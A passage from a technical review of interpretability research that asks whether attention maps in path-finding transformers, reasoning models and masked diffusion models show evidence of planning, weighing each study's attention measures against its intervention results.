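Sheshadri and colleagues combined the attention maps with activation patching, using two runs with the same tree but different goals. Replacing the state at the goal's position had a large effect before the first layer and little effect after it. Replacing the state where the two paths branch had a very large effect. This confirms that the first layer copies the goal to the positions where the model writes the path. Their account of the order in which the model visits the edges still rested on the maps. They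 said they were confused about the last two layers, and they doubted that such small problems resemble realistic planning.

Sheshadri and Levoso then took part in a fuller study. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a similar model that found the whole path in 99.7% of unseen trees. According to their account, it works in three steps:

1. The first layer copies the starting node of each edge to the position of the edge's end node.
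2. The first layer also copies the goal to the last position.
3. In each later layer, the head looks for the edge that ends at the node it has reached and copies that edge's starting node.

The model can thus climb one edge per layer, or five edges in six layers. To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with the same head's output on a different tree. Under this account, the head in layer 3, for example, supplies the node two edges above the goal, so its output from any other tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. After such replacements, the model performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five edges. Ablation would have shown only that the heads matter, while this test, called causal scrubbing, also supports a specific claim about what they copy.

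For longer paths, the model traces other parts of the tree at positions it does not otherwise need, such as commas, and later joins the pieces. The researchers used attention maps to work out which piece each position should hold, then patched those positions. Patching had no effect on paths of up to four edges and hardly any at five, but it had a clear effect on longer ones, confirming that the model used these intermediate results.

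### Small weights that carry the information

The last two heads of this model attend to the end node of every edge except those that leave the current node, which are the only edges the path could take next. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its end node and raises the score of its starting node. The scores of the possible next nodes are not lowered, because the heads do not attend to the edges leading to them. A reader who took the largest weights as the model's candidates for the next step would therefore pick the wrong nodes.

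In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) found something similar in small path-finding models without a causal mask. In some layers, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the information came from that one. They tested each weight both by setting it to zero and by raising it to the largest value in its row, because removing only large weights would have missed these links.

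Their models also used a different method, in which each node's position stored a set of nodes reachable from it and each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could grow exponentially with the number of layers rather than by one edge per layer. Evidence that one network traces paths backwards therefore does not guarantee that another does so on a similar task.

### A search strategy inferred from attention shares

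Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, inferred a model's strategy from its attention weights without changing the weights. The model is given a star-shaped graph with several branches of equal length and a target at the end of one branch, and it has to name the first node on that branch. Looking only at nearby nodes does not help, because all the branches look alike.

For a small transformer with eight layers of one head, they added up the attention from the last position over all layers and calculated

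backtracking ratio = attention on the correct branch / attention on all branches

If attention is uniform, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of branches. With branches four steps long, the model never did better than chance. The ratio was 0.34 for three branches, 0.25 for four and 0.20 for five, almost exactly the uniform values. With branches three steps long, the model solved all three cases, and the ratio was much higher. The maps also showed attention moving from the target towards the centre over the layers. Xu and colleagues conclude that the successful models seem to trace the path backwards.

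This is plausible, but the ratio only shows that the last position attends mostly to the correct branch. The model could have found that branch at other positions, as Brinkmann's model did for parts of long paths, and attended to it afterwards. A uniform ratio doesn't prove failure either, because with two branches the ratio was close to 0.5 whether or not the model solved the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that with only two branches, the model can check one and choose the other by elimination. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a similar reverse order in models trained to predict more than one token at a time, and reports that the maps of a larger model, with eight layers of eight heads, look the same.

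### From boards and graphs to ordinary text

Leela always has a position for the square h4, whether or not a piece will move there. An autoregressive model that is about to write "took an umbrella" has no position for "umbrella" unless the word already occurs in the text. Most of the path-finding models also have a causal mask, but their prompts name every node, so they can attend to a future step by attending to an earlier mention of it. The nearest equivalents in ordinary text are tasks such as quoting a passage, where the upcoming words are already in the context. Masked diffusion models, unlike autoregressive ones, have positions for later words.

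Training differs as well. Developers train Leela's network to match the results of a search through future moves, which directly rewards look-ahead in a way that next-token prediction does not. The small path-finding models are trained on a single task, and even the block-stacking models needed fine-tuning. Language is also harder to test than a chess puzzle with one correct line, because a sentence can usually continue in many ways and researchers rarely know which later word to look for.

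Xu and colleagues tested whether large language models can solve the star graphs without writing out any steps. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o solved graphs with branches of up to five steps. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven steps with only examples in the prompt. Such models can evidently carry out several steps of a search in one forward pass, but these results are based on the models' answers rather than their attention weights.

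When the researchers gave a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B longer branches than it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct branch. This hints that the model traced the path back from the target and stopped too early. Qwen's parameters are public, so researchers could test this explanation by replacing the outputs of individual attention heads, as Brinkmann and colleagues did.

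## Attention patterns in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often over thousands of tokens. A plan can appear in this reasoning trace as ordinary text ("Let me convert the number to decimal first"), and every later position can attend to it. Two studies from 2025 used attention maps of reasoning traces to find the words or sentences that steer the rest of a solution, and both connected their findings to planning. One also suggests that the maps show a model preparing a word before writing it, which is a much stronger claim.

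### Two measures taken from a finished solution

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, studied Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. After the model wrote a solution, the researchers ran the problem and solution through it once more and saved the attention maps.

The researchers sorted the heads by how far back each attends on average. For each row of a head's map, they multiplied each weight by its distance in tokens and added up the results. They then averaged these sums over all rows of the solution to get the head's look-back distance. The heads with the shortest distances (the lowest 30%, for instance) formed a local group, and those with the longest formed a global group. The researchers then averaged the maps within each group.

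Their first measure, Windowed Average Attention Distance (WAAD), uses the average map of the local heads:

WAAD at position *t* = sum over all *s* ≤ *t* of (weight from *t* to *s*) × min(*t* − *s*, 10)

This is the look-back distance of a single row, except that any distance above 10 counts as 10. The table shows the calculation for two tokens of the phrase "by the way", with made-up weights.

| Row | Weight on itself | 1 token back | 2 tokens back | 15 tokens back | Distance without the limit | WAAD |
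|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| way | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The second measure, Future Attention Influence (FAI), uses the global heads and reads the map by column:

FAI at position *s* = average weight that later positions *t* give to *s*

If four later positions give a token weights of 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, its FAI is their average, 0.25. A token that gets 1.00 from one of them and nothing from the others has the same FAI, so the measure does not distinguish steady attention from a single lookup. Li and colleagues averaged over all later positions in the solution for their analysis, but only over positions 10 to 50 tokens later in their training experiments.

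### The "preplan-and-anchor" reading

WAAD follows a sawtooth pattern. It is low inside familiar phrases, where the local heads attend to the previous few tokens, and it jumps where a new phrase begins. FAI is high for a small number of tokens, many of which state intermediate results or definitions.

Li and colleagues combine the two into a recurring two-step pattern. At the start of a phrase, the model attends to distant context and writes an introductory token, which they call a preplan token. An anchor token, which many later positions attend to, appears at the same position or just after it. They suggest that when the model makes a key point, "it may have already planned it in advance" and writes the introductory token first to keep the text fluent.

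They checked the pattern on 70 problems. At WAAD peaks, the model's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) averaged 0.36, compared with 0.24 over all tokens. They found that 52.5% of FAI peaks coincided with or followed a WAAD peak, compared with 36.9% when they shuffled the positions. The rhythm is therefore more common than expected by chance, but almost half of the anchors do not fit it.

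The order of events is also less clear than the description suggests. The model computes the attention row for "by" only after writing "by", so a long look-back in that row may help it choose "the" but cannot have helped it choose "by". The definition of WAAD does not shift the rows to allow for this. If the researchers used the definition as written, a WAAD peak marks what the model attended to after writing the introductory token.

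Attention sinks complicate both measures. A head that attends mostly to the first token has a very long look-back distance, so it can end up in the global group even though it copies almost nothing. In the local group, weight on a sink counts as a distance of 10, the same as retrieving a useful fact. Punctuation is also a problem. Li and colleagues found that commas, full stops and line breaks attract extra attention in many layers and heads. They suspect that the model gathers information there, but they did not test this.

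Ordinary grammar may explain some of the rhythm. English phrases often open with a function word and continue with a content word, as in "the total cost". Uncertainty is high at the start of a phrase because many phrases could begin there. Later sentences are more likely to refer back to "cost" than to "the". A text would then show introductory tokens followed by anchors whether or not the model had chosen "cost" in advance.

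### Forcing a different word

To test whether tokens with high FAI matter, Li and colleagues replaced the token at a chosen position with another of the model's likely tokens. They then let the model continue, always taking the most probable next token. They compared the new continuation with the original by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct content words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If each continuation has ten distinct content words and they share seven, the similarity is 7/13, or about 0.54.

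Across the 70 problems, the similarity averaged 0.534 after changes at high-FAI positions and 0.631 after changes at low-FAI ones. The high-FAI change had the larger effect in 87% of trials, but the average gap was moderate, and even low-FAI changes altered a good part of the text.

In one of their examples, the model had to work out what Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days. Its solution began "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days". The table shows what happened when they replaced single words.

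| Original word | FAI | Replacement | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| much | high | many | 0.383 | different method, correct answer |
| much | high | long | 0.255 | a different question, wrong answer |
| spends | low | will | 0.946 | same method, correct answer |
| over | low | in | 1.000 | same text apart from this word |

This intervention shows that the choice of "much" had large consequences, but it tests the word rather than the attention it receives. After "To determine how long", a fluent writer has to continue with a question about time, whatever the attention weights on "long" are. "Over 30 days" and "in 30 days" mean the same thing, so swapping one for the other doesn't require the following text to change. A test of the attention would leave "much" in place and stop the global heads from attending to it. It should also compare words that were equally uncertain and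 equally early in the text, which Li and colleagues do not describe doing.

The result is not evidence of a plan either. If the model had settled on its method before writing "much", we might expect it to return to that method after a forced "many". Instead it reached the same answer by a different method. This suggests that the words already written largely determined the method, although the forced word could also have overridden a plan.

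### Extra credit in training

Li and colleagues then used the two measures to train models. They started with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and learns from those that score above the group's average. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit. The new versions gave 40% of the tokens 1.5 times the usual credit when a solution did well.

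They chose these tokens in three ways. Local-chunk credit went to tokens where WAAD changed sharply, and global-anchor credit went to the tokens with the highest FAI. Coupled credit also went to high-FAI tokens, but if an anchor was almost determined by the words before it, part of its bonus went to the introductory token instead. For comparison, they gave extra credit to random tokens and to high-entropy tokens.

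The table shows accuracy in percent. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target number. CrossThink-QA is a set of questions from many fields. The maths columns show averages over five benchmarks and give the model's size and the maximum length in tokens.

| Extra credit for | Countdown | CrossThink-QA | Maths, 4B, 1K | Maths, 8B, 1K | Maths, 4B, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
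| no tokens (GRPO) | 52.6 | 48.0 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| random tokens | 55.0 | 47.8 | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| high entropy | 57.7 | 48.0 | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| local-chunk | 59.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| global-anchor | 60.4 | 49.6 | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| coupled | 63.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

All three attention-based versions beat the comparisons in every column. When Li and colleagues instead gave the extra credit to the 40% of tokens with the lowest scores, the 8-billion-parameter model's maths average fell to between 32.5 and 37.6, below ordinary GRPO. The measures therefore contain information useful for training.

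The size of the gain is less certain. The same model scored 43.2 with coupled credit for 40% of the tokens, but only 40.6 with 20% and 40.2 with 60%, so most of the improvement depended on this setting. If the researchers picked 40% because it did best on these benchmarks, the 43.2 somewhat overstates how well the method works.

A gain in accuracy also doesn't show why the signal works. Extra credit for tokens with high FAI would help if those tokens were intermediate results that later steps need, and a model can write and reuse an intermediate result without having planned it. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) uses a similar signal in reinforcement learning to decide where a model should try another continuation. For each head, it adds up the attention a step receives from later steps, then uses the largest total as the step's score. Most high-scoring steps involved planning or self-verification,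 but "planning" here refers to the content of the step's text.

Li and colleagues' strongest defence is that their two experiments support each other. Changing a high-FAI token alters the rest of the solution more than changing a low-FAI one, and extra credit helps at high-scoring tokens but hurts at low-scoring ones. A measure of meaningless attention would be unlikely to pass both tests, and random credit did not help in maths. This is a good argument that attention maps can locate influential words, even if the weights themselves don't cause that influence.

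The wording of *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* has changed partly in this direction. The 2025 version called attention "a mechanistic blueprint of reasoning itself" and described a preplan-and-anchor "mechanism". The later conference version calls attention "a natural substrate for interpreting LLM reasoning" and describes a "regularity", although its summary for general readers still says that some tokens "act as planners".

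### Receiver heads and the sentences they favour

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed written reasoning sentence by sentence. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and ten difficult maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace, which averaged 144 sentences. Another language model sorted the sentences into eight types, such as stating a plan, recalling a fact, calculating, expressing doubt and checking earlier work.

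For each head, the researchers averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences and calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones. They left out pairs fewer than four sentences apart to focus on long-range connections. Some heads spread their attention fairly evenly, while others concentrated it on a few sentences. The researchers measured this concentration with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and called the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads.

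Receiver heads are fairly stable. When the researchers split the problems into two halves, the heads' kurtosis correlated at 0.67 between the halves. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the correlation between randomly chosen heads was 0.45, which means that much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

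Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received very little. Li and colleagues later compared receiver heads with their own global heads and found that 60.8% of the FAI peaks in the receiver heads were also peaks in the global heads, against 22.4% expected by chance. They take this as mutual confirmation. But both scores measure attention from later text, so some agreement is expected.

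Bogdan and colleagues point out that a sentence's position affects its score. Later sentences share attention with more other sentences, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer on average to the text that follows them, which raises them. The researchers found no sign in exploratory checks that this invalidated their results, and they did not correct for it beyond leaving out the nearest sentences.

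### Resampling and blocking

Bogdan and colleagues supplemented their study of attention with two other methods, resampling and blocking. In the resampling method, they had the model continue a trace 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with something that had a different meaning. They counted the sentence as important if the final answers differed a lot between the two sets. In the blocking method, they stopped all later tokens from attending to a sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

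One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading zero does not count. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell steadily until sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value" and proposes converting the number to decimal. The chance then rose sharply. When the model wrote "Let me think about the conversion process" instead, it got the answer wrong.

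In sentence 12, another part of the same solution, the model doubts its 20-bit answer. Blocking attention to that sentence strongly affected sentence 43, which states the conflicting result of 19, and sentence 66, which attributes the conflict to leading zeros. The intervention showed that the model was using sentence 12 in both later sentences.

Across all 20 traces, the three methods agreed only weakly.

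| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 |
| Attention from receiver heads and blocking | 0.19 |
| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 |
| Blocking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

Resampling is noisy, which lowers any correlation with it. It also includes indirect effects, while blocking measures only direct ones. The correlation between receiver heads and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so it is probably real. But the correlation is only 0.22, so a sentence's attention score is a weak predictor of how much that sentence matters.

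The methods also disagree about some types of sentence. Plans and expressions of doubt scored high on both attention and resampling. Sentences that check earlier work received a lot of attention, but replacing them had little effect on the final answer. For a third measure of importance, the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. Calculations scored highest on this measure. A calculation can change the model's immediate answer even if an earlier plan had made that calculation almost inevitable.

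Bogdan and colleagues also tested the model with some heads removed. Its accuracy on 32 problems was 64% with all 1,920 heads in place, and removing 128 receiver heads made no significant difference. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy to 28%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%. Receiver heads as a group therefore seem to matter more than other heads, but only when over a quarter of the network's heads are missing. Removing a head also eliminates everything else it does, so the experiment does not show that accuracy fell because the model lost attention to planning sentences.

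Other researchers have used the scores less cautiously. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reuses receiver heads in a smaller model and treats the attention a sentence receives as identifying "which sentences are influential". Bogdan and colleagues warn that attention weights do not measure causality. They defend the scores as a guide that needs no additional runs of the model, and a correlation of 0.22 supports little more than that.

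### Plans on the page and plans in the model

Sentence 13 in the binary example is a plan in the everyday sense, because the model wrote down what it would do next and then did it. Later sentences that attend to it draw on a plan that anyone can read in the text. The attention map adds some evidence that the model went back to this sentence, but it does not show that the model had chosen the decimal conversion before writing the sentence, or that it had already worked out the result.

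WAAD, FAI and receiver-head scores all measure attention to text that already exists. FAI and receiver-head scores can be calculated only after the later text has been written. One would therefore expect a high score for a plan that the model followed, but also for a mistake it later corrected, or a number or definition it reused.

Part of the experiment by Bogdan and colleagues shows how far such patterns can come from the text alone. They fed the reasoning traces to an ordinary version of the Qwen model, which had not written them. The sentences with the highest scores received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the ordinary one, which suggests that training a model to reason sharpens its attention. But the same comparison with a Llama model found no difference. A model can evidently concentrate its attention on certain sentences of a solution it did not write and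 so cannot have planned.

Li and colleagues also computed their attention maps from finished text, so the same check would work for the rhythm they found. If WAAD and FAI peaks alternated just as regularly in solutions written by people, the rhythm would reflect how solutions are written rather than how this model prepares them. Finding hidden planning would require an intervention on the model's internal state at an introductory token, like those Nainani and colleagues used on short programs.

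*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports that in correct solutions, attention from the answer moves forward through the reasoning trace and stays on key points, while in incorrect solutions it is diffuse. The paper interprets the orderly pattern as a sign of certainty. But a clear, well-organized trace could produce the same pattern, since it would be easier to attend to in order and more likely to be right.

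### Attention interventions against removing steps

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of tracing a reasoning step back to earlier ones. Its own method, AttriCoT, deletes the earlier steps one at a time and records how much less likely the model becomes to write the later step. A linear model then gives each earlier step a score. The paper also adapts the blocking method from *Thought Anchors*, but deletes a step's text instead of blocking attention to it.

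The researchers designed their attention method to use less computation. It sets the weights on a step to zero in a single layer, scales up the remaining weights so they add to 1 again, and estimates the effect on the output by skipping all later layers. They also asked language models to rank the earlier steps by importance.

To score a ranking, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how much the probability of the later step fell. The table shows the results on GSM8K (higher is better). For the last two methods, it gives the best variant for each model.

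| Method | DeepSeek-Llama 8B | DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| *Thought Anchors*, with deletion | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Ranking by a language model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention in one layer | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

The attention method scored only about a third to a half as high as AttriCoT. It usually did worse than asking a language model, but took much less compute. Its results also depended heavily on the layer. In one model, the score ranged from 32 to 66 across the five layers Wei and colleagues tried, and the table uses the best layer.

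This is evidence against a shortcut, not against attention in general. If the model attends to a step in several layers, blocking attention in only one of them can leave most of the step's influence intact, and skipping the later layers discards whatever they would have done with the information. The scoring also favours AttriCoT, because both delete steps. Wei and colleagues did not test receiver heads or blocking in all layers. They list no random ranking, so it is unclear how much better than chance the attention method did.

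As measured by AttriCoT, a step's influence falls rapidly over the next few steps and then levels off into a long tail. The receiver-head scores in *Thought Anchors* leave out the nearest sentences, where much of the direct influence probably lies.

### Signs of importance before the later steps exist

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning step is important from the model's internal states at that step, which cannot depend on later text. They called a step important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it.

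The probes were right at least 80% of the time in five reasoning models, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model that judged the steps from their text alone, was right at most 60% of the time. When the researchers hid the problem and the earlier steps from the reasoning models, the probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, so the signal depends partly on how a step fits into the solution so far.

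These probes come closer to showing planning than WAAD or FAI, because they detect information about a step's future role before the model writes the steps that use it. But a model could represent that a result will be needed without having chosen what to do with it, and the probes do not show that the model uses this information.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that a step's importance correlated only weakly with its type. This fits poorly with the idea that planning sentences matter most, although the studies measured different things. Bogdan and colleagues replaced a sentence and let the model write a new continuation, while Nikankin and colleagues deleted steps from a finished solution. A sentence that proposes a method can strongly affect how the model continues, even if it is no longer needed once the resulting calculation is written out.

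## Attention to mask and filler tokens

A masked diffusion model has a position for every word it is going to write, so its attention maps can show weight on positions it has not yet filled. An autoregressive model comes closest to this when its input contains filler, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. In both cases, attention weight alone does not show whether the position holds anything useful. Researchers have tested this directly for dots by swapping the model's internal states at those positions, but the main studies of masks have mostly measured attention weights, accuracy or the order in which the model writes.

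### Filling in a row of masks

To train a masked diffusion model, developers replace a random share of the tokens in each text with a mask token and have the model predict the originals. The share varies from a few tokens to nearly all of them, so the model learns to fill gaps at every stage. To write, it starts from a prompt followed by a fixed number of masks. With "Because of the rain, Mia" and three masks, the process might go like this:

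1. The model processes the whole row at once and computes the probability of every possible token at each mask. Its best guesses might be "took" (0.4), "an" (0.5) and "umbrella" (0.7).
2. The program keeps the most confident guess, "umbrella", and leaves the other two masks in place.
3. The model processes the new row, which now includes "umbrella", and guesses again. This continues until no masks remain.

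The program can also keep several guesses per step, which is faster. Since the model can fill the gaps in any order, the words that help it fill a gap may be on either side. A causal mask would prevent the position of "took" from using "umbrella", so these models don't use one.

In step 1, the first mask may attend to the third. In the first layer, this attention cannot convey which word will go there, because every mask starts as the same token vector. Later layers can use information that earlier layers have gathered at the third mask, but the standard procedure carries only the chosen tokens to the next step. If "umbrella" was a strong candidate at the third mask but was not chosen, the model has to work it out again.

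*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) used small diffusion models with only attention layers to study how identical masks come to attend to different places. In the first layer, one head gave each mask information about the word to its left, and another gave it information about the word to its right. Induction heads in the next layer used both to find a passage with the same neighbours and copy the missing word from it. In two-layer models, repeating a passage raised the log-probability of the correct word by 4.13 when the other copy came before the gap and by 4.07 when it came after. Attention to a later position can therefore be ordinary copying of a word that is already there.

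### Sinks that move ahead of the text

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi et al., 2025) examined three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LLaDA was trained from the start to fill in masks, and MMaDA is a later version of it that also handles images. Both fill blocks of text from left to right, but can fill the positions within a block in any order. Dream began as an autoregressive model and can fill any position at any time. It still predicts each token from the position before it, so if "umbrella" belongs at the third mask, a trace of it might be at the second instead.

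Dream, LLaDA and MMaDA all had attention sinks, and many of these moved, unlike the first-token sinks in autoregressive models. In Dream, a sink often started at the rightmost mask and shifted left as the model filled in the text. LLaDA's sinks usually formed on punctuation, spaces and end-of-text tokens and lasted several steps before vanishing, though one lasted only one step. In some LLaDA heads, the masks attended to one sink and the visible words to another. MMaDA's sinks hardly moved.

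Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, with Llama 3.1 8B as an autoregressive comparison.

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| LLaDA | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| MMaDA | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The reported loss from blocking one sink is below 1%, although Dream lost 3 points here. On a set of programming problems, blocking one sink did not lower any diffusion model's score, while Llama's fell from 66% to zero.

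Rulli and colleagues suggest that blocking a sink affects diffusion models less because, at each step, they fill in only the tokens they are most confident about. Blocking a sink probably lowers the model's confidence at the positions that relied on it, so the model fills in those positions at a later step. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The small losses are evidence against the idea that the model depends on a plan held at one strongly attended position. The model could still have a plan, because several masks could hold the same information. The experiment also blocked the strongest sinks whether they were unwritten positions or commas the model had already written, so it does not show the effect of blocking unwritten positions alone.

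Rulli and colleagues say it is unclear what kind of information the model stores in sinks at future positions. They speculate that such sinks could help with planning by providing "a reference anchor in the future", but no experiment in the paper tests this.

### Floating attention as a structural frame

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, call much the same movement "attention floating". They averaged the attention maps over heads and tracked the columns with the most weight in LLaDA and Dream. For one question, the strongest column in the first layer started near position 17, moved to position 34 after step 14 and reached position 46 after step 26. The last layer had fewer heavy columns, and they were in different places.

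They interpret these floating positions as a frame for the text. In their view, attention in the earlier layers increasingly settles on tokens that mark layout and boundaries, then shifts to content words in the deeper layers. They split each attention score into the lengths of the query and key vectors and the angle between them. In the middle layers, both length and angle favored the floating positions. In the deeper layers, the floating positions had shorter vectors than other positions, and the scores of ordinary words caught up.

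A frame of this kind could be a plan for the layout if the model set it before choosing the words. But in Dai and colleagues' count, 61% of floating positions held line breaks, 29% held end-of-text tokens and only about 2% held masks. The finding is therefore mainly about structural tokens that are already visible. Line breaks can hold information about upcoming text, as the work on paragraph breaks in autoregressive models suggests, but Dai and colleagues did not look for it.

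The researchers tested a different part of the account by disabling 50 heads that attend to the relevant passage when the model answers a question. Dream's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 38.7% to 18.0%, while disabling 50 random heads lowered it only to 37.6%. LLaDA's fell from 55.3% to 43.5%, compared with 54.9% for random heads. These heads matter for using retrieved text, but the result does not show that the model needs the floating tokens as a frame. Blocking attention to those tokens only in the early layers would test whether it does.

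Dai and colleagues also credit floating attention as the reason diffusion models benefit more from supplied documents. The documents raised average scores by 13.2 points for Dream and 25.7 for LLaDA, both diffusion models, compared with 7.4 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. The models differ in training as well as attention, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

### Extra masks make LLaDA less accurate

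Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, found that models' accuracy dropped when they added extra masks. They had expected the masks to make models draw more evenly on their context. The result counts against the idea that masks give a model useful room to work, since extra masks should then do no harm and might help.

The researchers used 16 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as picking the adjective out of three words. The model had to infer the rule from 10 relevant examples mixed with 40 examples of a different task. The researchers added varying numbers of masks after the answer position, ran the model once and scored only the answer. A second test used dots instead of masks. The table gives the largest drops for LLaDA, in percentage points.

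| Version of LLaDA | Extra masks | Extra dots |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 23 | 3 |
| Instruction-tuned | 27 | 10 |

The harm therefore came mostly from the mask tokens themselves, not from the long row of identical tokens. It generally grew with the number of irrelevant examples and was worst when the relevant examples were right next to the question. Dream was more robust, losing 6 points in its base version and 8 in its tuned version with around 20 extra masks, and dots affected it about as much as masks did.

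Piskorz and colleagues conclude that the masks draw the model's attention away from the context. Their evidence is accuracy, which shows that the masks interfere but not that attention weights cause the interference. Filling in the extra masks over 40 steps restored the lost accuracy, especially when the model started with the ones it was most confident about. Training LLaDA to give the same answer regardless of the number of masks also made it much more robust.

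The result is consistent with the idea of a structural frame, since a one-word answer needs no frame and the extra masks were not part of the answer. But it shows that masks influence a model even when they correspond to no word in the answer, so heavy attention to a mask does not necessarily help.

A model can also use masks to estimate how far along it is in filling in a text. Catruna and Radoi trained a probe to predict the share of masked tokens in a text from the internal state at one position. The probe failed on the input vectors but explained 82 to 91% of the variation after the first attention layer. They then kept the words near a gap fixed and added masks far away, which made the model less certain about the missing word. When they copied only the part of the internal state that encodes the share of masks from a heavily masked text to a lightly masked one, this reproduced about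 40% of the effect on average. A random change of the same size had very little effect.

These were attention-only models with two or three layers, and larger models may differ. But the experiment provides a tested explanation of why a model might attend to masks without having a plan. It may also help explain the distraction effect, since a long row of extra masks would signal to LLaDA that generation had barely begun.

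### Solving a path from the goal end

Some diffusion models do better than autoregressive ones on puzzles that seem to require planning. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, using small models of both kinds trained on star-shaped graphs like those in the path-finding studies of autoregressive models. The models had the same basic architecture and the same kind of training data.

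Here is a small example. The prompt lists six connections in random order, followed by the start, 1, and the goal, 3:

8 → 3, 1 → 7, 4 → 2, 1 → 5, 7 → 4, 5 → 8

The two branches are 1 → 7 → 4 → 2 and 1 → 5 → 8 → 3, so the answer is 1, 5, 8, 3. An autoregressive model writes 1 and must then choose between 7 and 5. To choose correctly, it has to connect 5 to 8 and 8 to 3 before writing 8 or 3. Each further step on the branch adds another connection that the model must make in advance.

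A diffusion model can start at the other end:

| Step | Path so far | What the model needs to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ 3 | the goal, which is in the prompt |
| 2 | □ □ 8 3 | the only connection that ends at 3 |
| 3 | □ 5 8 3 | the only connection that ends at 8 |
| 4 | 1 5 8 3 | the start, which is in the prompt |

Each step takes at most one lookup, however long the branch is. By the time the model fills in the difficult second position, the node after it is already in place, so the model no longer has to choose between branches at the fork.

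Trainin and colleagues recorded the order in which the trained model filled the positions in 20,000 test graphs. It consistently worked from the goal back to the start. On a graph with forks at both ends and a known node in the middle, it worked outwards from that node. As the graphs grew, the autoregressive models needed far more training examples than the diffusion models, and some had not learned the task after 50 million examples.

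Changing the task confirmed that the order in which the models write the path explains most of the difference. Both kinds of model needed similar amounts of training when they had to write the path backwards, and also when they had to predict only the first node after the fork, which removed the diffusion model's intermediate steps. Giving the models that node made the task about equally easy for both.

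The diffusion model's advantage also shrank when it had to write several tokens at once. On paths of 20 nodes, average accuracy per position was 99.96% with one token per step and 99.6% with two, but 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. When the researchers made the model finish the first half of a path before starting the second, it filled the first half from left to right. LLaDA also writes in blocks, so it could use the backward method only within each block.

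Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models "did not actually learn to 'lookahead'" and had found a shortcut. This seems right. The model had already written 8 and 3 when it chose 5, though somebody who saw only the finished path might think it had foreseen them. The evidence shows why an answer whose last word was written first can look planned without any hidden plan. It does not show what the masks contained, because it comes from the order of writing, the training results and internal states rather than from attention maps.

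In ordinary text, the last word is rarely in the prompt and often has many possible predecessors. The researchers also compared released models on larger puzzles, and the diffusion models did better on number puzzles and Sudoku. The models differ in size and training, so the comparison does not show that the released diffusion models also work backwards.

### Circuits before and after retraining

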